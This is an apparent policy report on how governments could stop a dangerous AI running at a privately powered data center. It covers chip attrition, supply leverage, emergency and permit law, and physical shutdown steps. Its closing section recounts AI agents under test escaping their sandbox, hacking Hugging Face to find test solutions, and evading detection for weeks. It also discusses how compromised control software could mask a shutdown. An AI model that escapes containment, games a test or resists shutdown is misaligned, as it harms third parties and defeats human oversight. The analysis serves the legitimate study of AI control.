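A bank, court or lender that blocked the company's money could therefore stop the campus indirectly, by leaving suppliers and workers unpaid. This would probably take weeks or months, because suppliers often bill monthly and may wait before they cut off a large customer. A company with other income could keep paying for a campus that earned nothing. A company that had borrowed heavily to build its only campus would be in more trouble, especially if officials had cut the fiber, which would end its income from AI services the same day.

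### Software and security updates

A cluster can keep computing without software updates, and installing them often causes short interruptions. While training Llama 3, Meta updated its system software about once a day, a few servers at a time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) notes that an urgent security fix for GPU drivers can require rebooting the whole system.

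Over months, missing updates would leave faults uncorrected. Salpekar and colleagues describe a bug in the firmware, or built-in software, of storage drives that stopped them from saving data. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a fault between network cards and switches that engineers fixed with new firmware. Nvidia and other manufacturers control their products' firmware, but much of the other software is open for anyone to change. The campus's own AI could perhaps write some of the missing fixes, but devices that require the manufacturer's digital signature would reject any firmware it wrote.

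A campus that stayed online without security fixes would become easier to break into, which might help officials who wanted to stop it. The campus would also need to renew the digital certificates that prove its websites are genuine. Public certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 200 days. Certificate companies could therefore make it hard for the campus to serve ordinary web users within about seven months by refusing renewals, though computing inside the campus would continue.

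### How long 100,000 chips would last

No company seems to publish how many of its AI chips fail permanently. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned research note, estimates 2.5 to 6 percent a year, with a central figure of 4 percent. The 6 percent figure assumes that every interruption Meta blamed on a faulty GPU during Llama 3 training was a permanent failure. The newer Meta data imply about eight hardware interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Many of those involved other parts or left the GPU usable, so 4 percent is plausible.

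If the rate stays constant and nobody replaces anything, the share of chips still working is:

share = e^(−annual failure rate × years)

*Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses the same formula for satellites that nobody can repair, and one of its examples is a failure rate of 10 percent a year. That rate might suit a campus where broken power supplies, memory and network cards also go unrepaired. The table applies both rates to 100,000 chips in servers of eight, assuming that chips fail independently.

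| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working chips, at 4% a year | 96,000 | 92,000 | 89,000 |
| Of which in servers with all eight working | 73,000 | 53,000 | 38,000 |
| Working chips, at 10% a year | 90,000 | 82,000 | 74,000 |
| Of which in servers with all eight working | 45,000 | 20,000 | 9,000 |

The losses of complete servers are close to what one operator has reported. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates are for servers, and no failed server returned to service, IBM would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its servers in a year.

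Training suffers sooner than inference because it usually needs complete servers working in sync. A server with one dead chip may have to drop out of the run, leaving its seven working chips idle, unless technicians combine the working chips from several servers. Each failure can also stop all the other servers. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, almost three times as often as the failure rate of their smaller cluster implies. If each restart takes ten minutes, the cluster spends only 44 percent of its time on useful training. Meta's new method lets most of the cluster continue while one group of chips restarts, which raises the figure to 80 percent.

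Some faults also take skilled people to find. In Meta's smaller cluster, seven servers caused 37 interruptions by producing wrong numbers, and engineers spent several hours to several days tracing each problem.

During inference, each copy of a model runs on a small group of chips, so a failure stops one copy while the others keep running. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports 5,762 restarts of such copies, each on eight GPUs or fewer, over about four months. The median recovery took 3.5 minutes, and most failures left the GPUs usable. A server left with seven working chips after a failure can still run a smaller model.

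An isolated campus could therefore run existing models for many years. Training a frontier model would get harder but might remain possible. If 4 percent of chips failed each year, 38,000 would still be in complete servers after three years, which is within Barnett's estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a frontier training run.

The owner could also prepare for these losses. Cui and colleagues estimate that operators need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than a job requires to cover failures. They assume that broken servers return to service, but the same surplus could cover permanent losses for a while. If losses ran at 4 percent a year, the surplus would last between 15 months and four and a half years. A stock of about 12,000 spare chips would replace three years of losses, if technicians were there to install them.

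### Optical parts

A large cluster connects its servers with optical fiber as well as copper wire. Plug-in devices called transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back, and they fail more often than copper cables. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that the Chinese cloud company Alibaba attributed 6.7 percent of its training failures to optical parts and 9.1 percent to network cards.

Estimates of how often links fail differ widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation in which each link lasts five years on average, so a job on 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that only 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches in Alibaba's data centers failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would have about two failures a day, which a small crew could handle with a stock of spares.

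Newer designs build the optics into the same package as the chip. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) reports that Meta found these links ran about five times longer between failures than links with plug-in parts, but technicians can't replace the optics separately. A campus with built-in optics would need fewer repairs, but it would lose a more valuable part with each failure.

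### Why chip production limits expansion more

One company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips. These companies' home governments, and the United States through its export rules, can therefore restrict the supply of new chips worldwide.

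Cutting off the supply of new chips would do little to a campus that is already running. If 4 percent of chips need replacing each year, a cluster of 100,000 needs about 4,000 replacements annually. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, so a buyer might obtain 4,000 without attracting much notice. Doubling the cluster in a year would take another 100,000 chips, 25 times the number needed for replacements.

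An owner without new chips could still get more work from the old ones with more efficient algorithms. If the owner or the campus's AI could match the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a threefold gain each year, the 96,000 chips left after one year could do work that would have needed almost 290,000 at the start. A chip embargo therefore wouldn't necessarily stop the campus's abilities from growing, though an isolated company might not match that rate, since much of the progress comes from researchers elsewhere.

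| Goal | Supplies the campus needs | Who could withhold them | When the loss would matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running today | Fuel, unless it uses solar or nuclear power; water, if its cooling evaporates it; fiber, if it serves outside users | Pipeline companies, water utilities, telecom companies | At once, or within days |
| Lasting for years | Workers, money, and parts for generators and computers | Employees, banks, customers, manufacturers | After weeks, months or years |
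| Expanding | Large numbers of new chips, more generators, land and permits | A few chip companies and their governments, equipment makers, local officials | Before the new computers start |

The supply of new chips is in the fewest hands, but withholding it works too slowly for an emergency.

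## Who can legally order a private power plant to stop

No American law expressly lets an official stop a data center because its AI is dangerous. Officials who wanted to do so would have to use a law written for another problem, such as an electricity shortage, polluted air or a leaking pipeline. Some of these laws allow an order within hours. But the problem the law covers would have to actually exist, and several of the laws apply only to sites on the public grid.

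### Curtailment and shutdown

Grid operators have the authority to curtail a customer, which means telling it to take less power from the grid. An AI emergency would instead call for a shutdown order, which would require the company to stop its computers.

The effect of a curtailment order depends on what generators the customer owns. A campus that can generate all the power it needs can stop importing power and keep every chip running, and the grid operator has no reason to object. An off-grid campus has no grid imports to curtail.

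Proposals for stronger curtailment tend to have the same limit. *Infrastructure Risk*, a policy guide from AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, advises cities to keep the right to reduce or shut off a data center's energy in an emergency, such as a heat wave, to protect other customers' supply. A city could write a similar clause about dangerous AI into its approval of an off-grid campus, but only where state law still gives the city a say.

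### Texas's rules for large customers

Texas's Senate Bill 6 applies mainly to new sites that draw 75 MW or more from the grid. It lets ERCOT make these sites cut their load or switch to backup generators, or have them disconnected, but only in a shortage and after ERCOT has used up most of the reserves it buys in the market.

The law has separate rules for netting arrangements, in which a new data center draws on a power plant that already serves the grid. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposal, and the state's utility commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. In the Freestone County case, the conditions include the 30-minute recall of the gas plant's output. During a recall, the data center can keep running in full only if its backup generators can supply all 760 MW.

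ERCOT therefore has a stronger claim on an existing grid plant that supplies a data center than on a new plant that a developer builds for itself. Other Texas rules also favor self-supply. When the state paused new data center connections in August 2026, it exempted sites that provided their own power.

### Federal rules for shared and private plants

In December 2025, FERC, the federal energy regulator, ruled on co-location, which means placing a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. The ruling covers the region served by PJM, the largest American grid operator. FERC found PJM's co-location terms unclear and inconsistent, and ordered PJM to write new ones. Under the order, a co-located data center can choose how much grid power it wants a firm right to and accept interruptible service for the rest. It pays for the grid service it chooses, and PJM can hold it to the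 limits of that service.

These are again rules about using the grid. A co-located campus that stays within its limit can run its computers as it likes, and a campus with no connection to PJM doesn't need PJM's terms.

The president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026. It requires FERC to revise its transmission pricing for large computing sites within 90 days, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners*. Sites that accept interruptible service must get a lower rate. This will probably benefit campuses with their own generators, since they can accept interruptions without losing much computing.

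The pricing rules cover only sites connected to the main grid. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which analyzed the bill a month before it passed, describes two other provisions. One would let states require a new data center to build or buy enough generation to meet its own demand. A state that used this provision to protect households from higher bills could end up with more campuses that can run without the grid. The other would require data centers to report their electricity use, and it defines a data center without mentioning a grid connection. If that wording survived, the government might get figures from off-grid sites that no utility meters.

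New Hampshire passed a law in 2025 that exempts electricity providers with no grid connection from utility regulation. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would exempt such providers from federal electricity regulation. Both measures leave air-pollution and pipeline-safety laws in place, so those laws would be the main remaining ways for officials to control an off-grid gas plant.

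### Emergency powers

The table compares the main powers an American official might try to use. The speeds are rough estimates of how soon someone could get a binding order. "Untested" means no known case closely resembles this use.

| Power | Who acts | Ground | Speed | Does it reach an off-grid plant? | What happens to the computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy Secretary | Emergency on the grid | Hours | Perhaps, by ordering a connection; untested | Nothing directly, but the plant's power might go elsewhere |
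| Federal Power Act, section 215A | President, then Energy Secretary | Attack on the grid or a solar storm | Hours | Probably not | They might lose grid power; untested |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT and utilities | Electricity shortage | Minutes to hours | No | They stop only if backup can't carry them |
| Clean Air Act permits | State agencies, the EPA or neighbors, through a court if the owner resists | Missing permit or broken conditions | Months or years | Yes | They stop if they have no other supply |
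| Clean Air Act, section 303 | EPA | Imminent danger from pollution | Hours or days | Yes | Same |
| Natural Gas Policy Act | President | Severe gas shortage | Days | Yes, through its fuel; untested | They stop if the site has no other fuel or supply |
| Pipeline-safety law | Transportation Department | Dangerous pipeline | Hours | Yes, through its pipeline | Same |
| Communications Act, section 706 | President | For cables, war or a threat of war | Hours | Yes; untested | They lose outside links but keep running |
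| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | Threat largely from abroad | Hours | Only with some foreign interest; untested | They keep running until supplies or money run short |
| Texas governor's disaster powers | Governor | Disaster from any cause | Hours | Yes; untested | They might stop if the state took over the plant |

For nuclear plants, the NRC can also order a reactor to shut down immediately on grounds of safety or security.

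### Orders that keep power plants running

Section 202(c) lets the Energy Secretary act without notice or a hearing, but only to order that electricity be connected, generated and delivered, not to order a plant to stop. The Energy Department has recently used it mainly to keep old coal plants open. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also authorized ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers to free up grid power for others.

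The Secretary might try to use section 202(c) to make a private plant send its power to the public instead of the data center's computers. That could work for a plant that already has a strong grid connection, but an off-grid plant would need one built first, which would take at least months.

The courts have also narrowed the power. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the department's order to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open. The court held that the department can use section 202(c) only when a risk to the grid's reliability calls for immediate federal action, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). Under that ruling, the department couldn't use the section against a dangerous AI that posed no such risk to the grid.

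The Campbell case also shows that an order can stay in force for a long time before a court finds it unlawful. The department issued the first order in May 2025 and extended it four times, so the plant had to operate for 450 days. An official who ordered a campus to stop on weak legal grounds might get weeks or months of compliance. But an AI company would lose far more money by stopping than a coal plant's owner loses by staying open, so it would probably go to a judge within hours to ask for the order to be suspended.

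Section 215A comes closer to covering an AI emergency. If the president declares that a cyberattack or physical attack threatens the grid, the Energy Secretary can order protective measures for 15 days at a time. If an AI were attacking power stations from a grid-connected campus, the Secretary might have grounds to order the utility to disconnect the campus. The orders bind companies that own, run or use the main grid, so they probably wouldn't apply to an off-grid campus, even if the attack came from there.

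### Pollution and fuel emergencies

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the clearest power to act quickly against an off-grid gas plant. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets it ask a federal court to stop pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. If going to court would take too long, the EPA can issue its own order, which lasts up to 60 days.

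This authority has worked quickly. In November 1971, when smog settled over Birmingham, Alabama, a federal judge closed 23 industrial plants with an order signed in the middle of the night. Rain cleared the air soon afterwards. In May 2021, after a refinery in the US Virgin Islands sprayed oil over nearby homes, the EPA ordered it to pause all operations for 60 days, though it had already stopped two days earlier.

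A gas plant with working pollution controls would rarely present that kind of danger. If officials exaggerated its pollution in order to stop the AI, a court could reject their reason. In 2019, the Supreme Court blocked a question on the census because the government's stated reason for adding it was a pretext. Officials would be in a much better position if the plant had actually broken the law, whatever their motive for enforcing it.

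The laws on gas supply have similar limits. The Transportation Department can restrict or close a pipeline without a prior hearing if the pipeline's condition presents an imminent hazard, but this power doesn't cover a safe pipeline that feeds a dangerous computer. The president can redirect gas to protect homes and other high-priority users, which would not ordinarily include a data center, but only in a severe shortage.

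An interstate pipeline company needs FERC's permission to abandon a service, so permanently cutting off a plant's gas on its own initiative could violate federal law as well as its contract.

### What presidents and governors could do

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close communication facilities. A national emergency is enough to close radio facilities, but closing cable facilities requires a war or a threat of war. An order to telecom companies would cut a data center campus off from outside networks but would not stop its chips. Government lawyers might argue that a data center is itself a communication facility, because the law defines the term broadly, but no court has ruled on this.

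The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has any interest. Many AI companies have foreign investors and suppliers, which might be enough of a connection. But the president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, which would be hard to do for an AI built and run in Texas by an American company. The Supreme Court also declined to read the law broadly in February 2026, when it ruled that the law doesn't authorize tariffs.

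A president could order the shutdown and claim an inherent power to protect the country. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because no law had authorized the seizure, but by then the government had controlled the mills for several weeks.

A governor may have a better legal argument than the president. In Texas, where developers have announced more on-site generation for data centers than in any other state, the governor can declare a disaster over an imminent threat of widespread damage or loss of life from any natural or man-made cause. The law explicitly lists a "cybersecurity event" as one such cause. During a disaster, the governor can commandeer private property, with compensation to the owner, and control who may enter and occupy buildings in the area. On their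 face, these powers cover taking over a gas plant to stop a rogue AI. No governor has tried anything like it, and a company would surely argue that an AI that had not yet harmed anyone was not a disaster.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

Air permits are the best test so far of whether officials and neighbors can stop an AI company's power plant. A company generally needs one permit to build a large source of air pollution and another to operate it, but xAI has run turbines for long periods without either.

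At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the first turbines arrived in the summer of 2024. The county treated turbines that stayed in one place for less than a year as temporary and exempt from permits. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI had as many as 35 turbines there, then removed 20 and got permits for the other 15. By the time the county issued those permits in July 2025, the site had grid power, and nobody had made xAI shut down its computers.

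### The lawsuit over Southaven

xAI used the same approach for Colossus 2, whose power plant is in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, state regulators wrote that they understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a trailer. xAI installed turbines between August and December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, which summarizes the court's account of the complaint. In January 2026, the EPA took the position that such turbines were not exempt.

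In March, the state approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines, but it did not cover the temporary ones already running. On April 14, the civil rights group NAACP sued xAI under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. The NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW and estimated that they could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is nearly seven times the 250 tons at which federal law generally requires a stricter construction permit.

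The Justice Department intervened in June and asked the court to dismiss the case. The department called the data center a matter of "paramount national security", according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said the military uses a version of Grok, xAI's model, for targeting and intelligence, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports.

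Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request on October 19. She found nothing in the Clean Air Act that lets the government end a citizen's lawsuit on its own, and didn't consider its national security concerns relevant to the case. On October 30, she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. Arnold & Porter expects an appeal on both issues (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026).

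| Date | Event in Southaven |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | State regulators accept that the turbines are temporary |
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs turbines |
| March 2026 | State approves 41 permanent turbines |
| April 14, 2026 | NAACP sues over at least 27 temporary turbines |
| October 2026 | Judge refuses two requests to dismiss the suit, which now concerns 69 turbines |

The case was six and a half months old when the judge ruled on October 30. She had not yet decided the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, a court order that could stop the turbines while the case continues. The state had extended the 12-month limit on some turbines by five months because the permanent ones were late. The number of turbines had more than doubled since the lawsuit began.

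Fines alone probably wouldn't stop a plant like this, because the company could treat them as another cost of getting power quickly. The maximum civil penalty under the Clean Air Act is roughly $125,000 a day for each violation. If a court fined xAI that much for each of the original 27 turbines, the total would be about $3.4 million a day. At market rates for renting chips, 495 MW of computing would bring in around $22 million a day.

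An injunction would be more effective, but the judge would have to weigh the public interest before granting one, and might then find the government's national security argument more persuasive. In 2008, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar partly because it thought training sailors mattered more than the possible harm to whales. The Southaven case also raises a problem for AI emergencies, because a government that uses a company's AI in a war may defend the data center instead of trying to stop it.

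Even an injunction might leave the computers running, because the NAACP wants the court to stop turbines that lack permits. xAI could lawfully switch to permitted turbines or buy grid power, if it had enough of either. The case would still matter for other developers. Laura Thoms, whose group Earthjustice helps represent the NAACP, told AFP that a loss for the NAACP would encourage data centers across the country to follow xAI's example, according to Gulf News.

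### Project Jupiter's air permit

Project Jupiter is an example of a developer waiting for permission. Its developers first applied for permits for gas turbines at two plants, each projected to emit just under 250 tons a year. A plant above that threshold usually has to install the best available pollution controls and go through a longer federal review. Splitting a large power supply into smaller plants can therefore save time, though regulators may decide that the plants count as one source. When Oracle switched to fuel cells, the developers withdrew those applications and applied again for a single plant.

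The new application is for 2.46 GW of Bloom Energy fuel cells. New Mexico's Environment Department scheduled a public hearing for September 14, 2026, and had until November 23 to decide. Opponents argued to the state's supreme court that the hearing was premature because the gas pipeline still lacked approval, according to KANW's *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* (2026). They also objected that the hearing officer had made it too hard for the public to take part. He withdrew from the case in August.

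The court suspended the permit process on August 23. On September 1 it refused the developers' request to resume part of it, although they warned that the November deadline could become impossible to meet. The court rejected the opponents' petitions on September 17, ending the 25-day suspension. A second stay had blocked the use of water from an emergency well during construction. "I’m a little surprised that they granted both stays," said Colin Cox, a lawyer for one of the groups, in *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (Bowling, 2026).

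The process had bigger problems than the court's suspension. In new computer modeling, pollutant concentrations were twice what the developers had predicted. The original forecast relied on a test of one 65-kilowatt fuel cell. Bloom multiplied the results by 37,800, so a small error in the test could become a large one for the plant. In October, Oracle announced a redesign that it expects to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 8.8 million to 5.7 million tons a year, according to KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The state then needed more time to review the changes.

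A request to dismiss the application as incomplete failed, and a new hearing officer moved the hearing to December 7. On November 3, the state and the developers asked to postpone it again. The Environment Department couldn't estimate how long its permit review would take, and the review was still under way in mid-November. The November 23 deadline passed without a final decision on whether the plant could be built, because the new schedule had already made that deadline moot.

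| Stage | Time taken |
| --- | --- |
| From the state's first agreement with the developer to mid-November 2026 | About 21 months, with no permit |
| State supreme court's suspension | 25 days |
| Delay of the hearing from its first date to its second | 12 weeks |
| Further delay | Unknown, probably into 2027 |

Work on the data center's buildings continued throughout, because the permit covered only the power plant. As with the pipeline, state officials have leverage because the plant isn't running yet. In Southaven, the turbines were already running when the lawsuit began, so each month in court helped xAI.

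Politics also affected how the states treated the two companies. Mississippi's regulators accepted that a power plant on trailers was temporary. In New Mexico, incoming governor Deb Haaland plans to pause new large data centers until the legislature passes rules for them. She wants the rules to cover openness, local jobs, renewable energy and water, according to KSFR's *Haaland defends position on data centers* (2026). A pause on new projects wouldn't necessarily stop a campus that already had its approvals.

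### Canceling a permit after the plant is running

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act will soon make it harder for agencies to revoke some permits, according to Hunton's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA*. They will be able to revoke a permit that was in effect on or after November 6, 2026, only in limited cases, including a violation, a change in the law, or a need to prevent urgent harm to life or the environment.

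The exception for urgent harm might cover a dangerous AI. But an agency that issues pollution or land permits would still have to persuade a court that stopping an AI was part of its job. If the court decided the agency had acted in bad faith, the developer could recover up to half its construction costs. For a $5 billion private plant, that could be $2.5 billion, which might make an official hesitate to act on uncertain evidence. The law mainly concerns federal approvals, and its effect on air permits that states issue under the Clean Air Act is less clear.

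The law also changes what happens when a court finds a mistake in an environmental review. The project's approval will normally stay in force for up to 180 days while the agency corrects the mistake. If this applies to Project Jupiter's pipeline, New Mexico could win its argument that the federal review was inadequate and still not stop construction.

### Laws on frontier AI

Several governments now have laws for the developers of the most capable models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to order a model or data center shut down.

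California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully and promptly, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who were training or running such models. A law like that could have covered an off-grid campus as easily as any other, because it applied to the computers regardless of their source of electricity.

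New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety plans, incident reports and fines. Illinois's law appears to do the same. Attorneys general in all three states might ask a court for an injunction under broader laws, but they would have to show that the company had broken one of those laws.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission ask a developer to reduce serious risks from a general-purpose model, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. Developers that refuse face fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. But these powers concern supplying the model in Europe, so a company could take a model off the European market and keep running it for its own research in Texas.

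### Britain's emergency powers

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is a general emergency law that could apply to a privately powered data center more directly than any US federal law. It covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Human welfare includes people's lives, property, communications and energy supply. The government can then make emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities or allow it to requisition or confiscate property. A minister can issue them alone if the usual procedure would cause a serious delay.

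The regulations must be necessary and urgent, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. The Act applies regardless of how a site gets its electricity, so the government could use regulations to order a company to switch off its computers as well as its power plant.

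The British government has also proposed a narrower power. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would treat larger data centers as essential services and let a minister give their operators instructions on national security grounds. No British government has used the emergency powers in the 2004 Act, even during the covid pandemic, when ministers asked Parliament for a new law instead.

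## Protection against attack versus ease of emergency shutdown

An official with the legal authority to shut down a data center campus must still physically stop its equipment, much of which the owner bought to keep the computers running whatever happens. Spare engines, a second gas pipeline and equipment for starting without outside electricity help the campus withstand sabotage, but they also make it harder for a government to shut it down.

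The permitted engines at the Shackelford County plant in Texas can supply roughly 23 to 32 percent more power than peak demand, so an attacker would have to disable about 115 to 150 of the 620 engines before any chips had to stop. An official shutting down engines one at a time would have to stop just as many. But the engines are grouped in ten power blocks, and an official who can enter the site with an electrician can disconnect those blocks from the computers, which most attackers can't do. A campus could therefore be hard to attack and still easy to shut down, if stopping it requires lawful access to the site and time to work there.

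### Attacks so far

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project describes the strikes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers that can run AI. In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center used by the Russian military. Opponents of AI have also used homemade explosives against equipment outside data centers. Owners don't have to report break-ins, so nobody has a reliable count of them.

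Grids have a longer history of attacks. In December 2015, hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian utilities and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within hours by driving to substations and working the breakers by hand. In December 2022, gunfire at substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for days. According to the American Security Project, US officials reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to US energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a war over Taiwan.

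An on-site power plant would have protected a campus from the attacks in Ukraine and North Carolina. It would protect much less against drones, because the plant stands beside the computers and one raid could hit both. The best protection against such a raid is a second campus elsewhere, but that makes an emergency shutdown harder because officials would have to stop both campuses.

### When 1,500 MW left the grid

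Data centers can disconnect from the grid within seconds, without a human decision. The loss of about 1,500 MW of load in Virginia on July 10, 2024, began when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line, according to Power Magazine. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. After several dips, the data centers stayed on their own power, following what Bauer (2025) calls a "3 strikes you're out" rule in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*.

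Grid operators had not expected this. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not of large customers. A sudden loss of load raises the grid's frequency and the voltage on lines that now carry less power. NERC (2026) has analyzed many similar events since 2022 and found that planning studies had predicted none of them.

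The largest such event in the PJM region came on July 22, 2026, when data centers drawing about 3 GW, according to Power Magazine, switched away from the grid. PJM's control room ordered power stations to reduce their output, and PJM reports that it rebalanced the grid within nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC's standards allow. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid" because the original fault had cleared normally.

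These events are evidence that a large grid can survive the sudden loss of several gigawatts of computing, so officials who needed to cut off a 1 GW campus in PJM's territory probably wouldn't cause a blackout. The risk could be higher on a smaller grid, or if they cut off ten campuses at once. Reducing the load over several minutes would be safer if there was time. Shutting down an off-grid campus wouldn't affect the grid.

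The events also confirm that disconnecting a data center from the grid doesn't by itself stop the computers, so an AI system in one of these data centers would probably have kept running without interruption.

### Stopping three 1 GW campuses

Suppose a dangerous AI system is running at a campus that needs 1 GW. In the first version, the campus gets all its power from the grid and has diesel generators that can carry its full load for one or two days. In the second, it is islandable, so either the grid or its own gas plant can carry the full load. In the third, it is off-grid and burns gas from a single pipeline, with no stored fuel. The times in the table are rough estimates because nobody has carried out such a shutdown.

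| Step | Grid-supplied, with diesel backup | Islandable | Off-grid gas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the danger | AI company, a victim or a government agency: minutes to weeks | Same | Same |
| Decide, if the company cooperates | Its managers or on-call staff: minutes to hours | Same | Same |
| Decide, if the company refuses | Officials, perhaps with a judge: hours to weeks | Same | Same |
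| Act, if the company cooperates | Its staff stop the software or open breakers: minutes | Same | Same |
| Act, if the company refuses | Utility disconnects the site in seconds; computers stop one or two days later, when the diesel runs out | Utility and pipeline company both cut supply; computers stop about an hour later | Pipeline company closes its valve; computers stop about an hour later |
| Act, if the control systems can't be trusted | People open the main breakers and shut off the diesel generators by hand: perhaps several hours | People open the breakers to both the grid and the gas plant by hand: an hour or more | People open the breakers at the gas plant by hand: perhaps an hour |

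If the company cooperates with a shutdown, the source of its power hardly matters. Staff can stop the software from their desks, and a high-voltage breaker interrupts the current in less than a tenth of a second once it gets the signal.

If the company refuses, the off-grid campus might stop more than a day before the one on the grid, but this depends on how much backup fuel each has. Microsoft's GPUs in Atlanta have no backup generators, so they would stop as soon as the utility disconnected them. An off-grid owner could also add a week of diesel or liquefied gas, and its campus would then run longer than the one on the grid.

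The islandable campus is the hardest to stop from outside because the utility and the pipeline company both have to act. If the utility obeys an order but the pipeline company challenges it in court, the computers keep running. A willing pipeline company could act quickly, since federal safety rules require many newer pipelines to have valves that the operator can close within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture.

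All three are slower to stop if someone, or an AI system, has taken over the control software. A screen in the control room might then show a breaker as open when it is closed. Someone would have to go to the breaker, look at its mechanical indicator and measure whether the cable beyond it still carries voltage. If the company also refused to help, police would need engineers from elsewhere who could find their way around an unfamiliar plant. That could take most of a day even if no one blocked them at the gate.

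### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is the best evidence so far of how long detection and shutdown take when a leading AI company's systems misbehave. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had isolated them from the internet, but they escaped through flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, then looked for the test's solutions at Hugging Face.

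The timeline comes mostly from a technical report by OpenAI, which had an interest in looking competent but included several embarrassing details. Times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 26 | Agents in an earlier training run reach the internet through the package server; an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
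| July 5–7 | Staff find that agents have taken over the package server, rebuild it and resume cyber tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives agents internal configuration data |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| July 13, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
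| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI identifies its agents as the likely attackers |
| July 23 | Staff report that everything using that family of models has been shut down |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and models derived from it |
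| July 29 | Staff find and shut down another version from the same family |

OpenAI began stopping the tests eight and a half days after Hugging Face's server first leaked internal data, and 22 days after the June alert. The July 19 alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff didn't yet know it was connected to Hugging Face.

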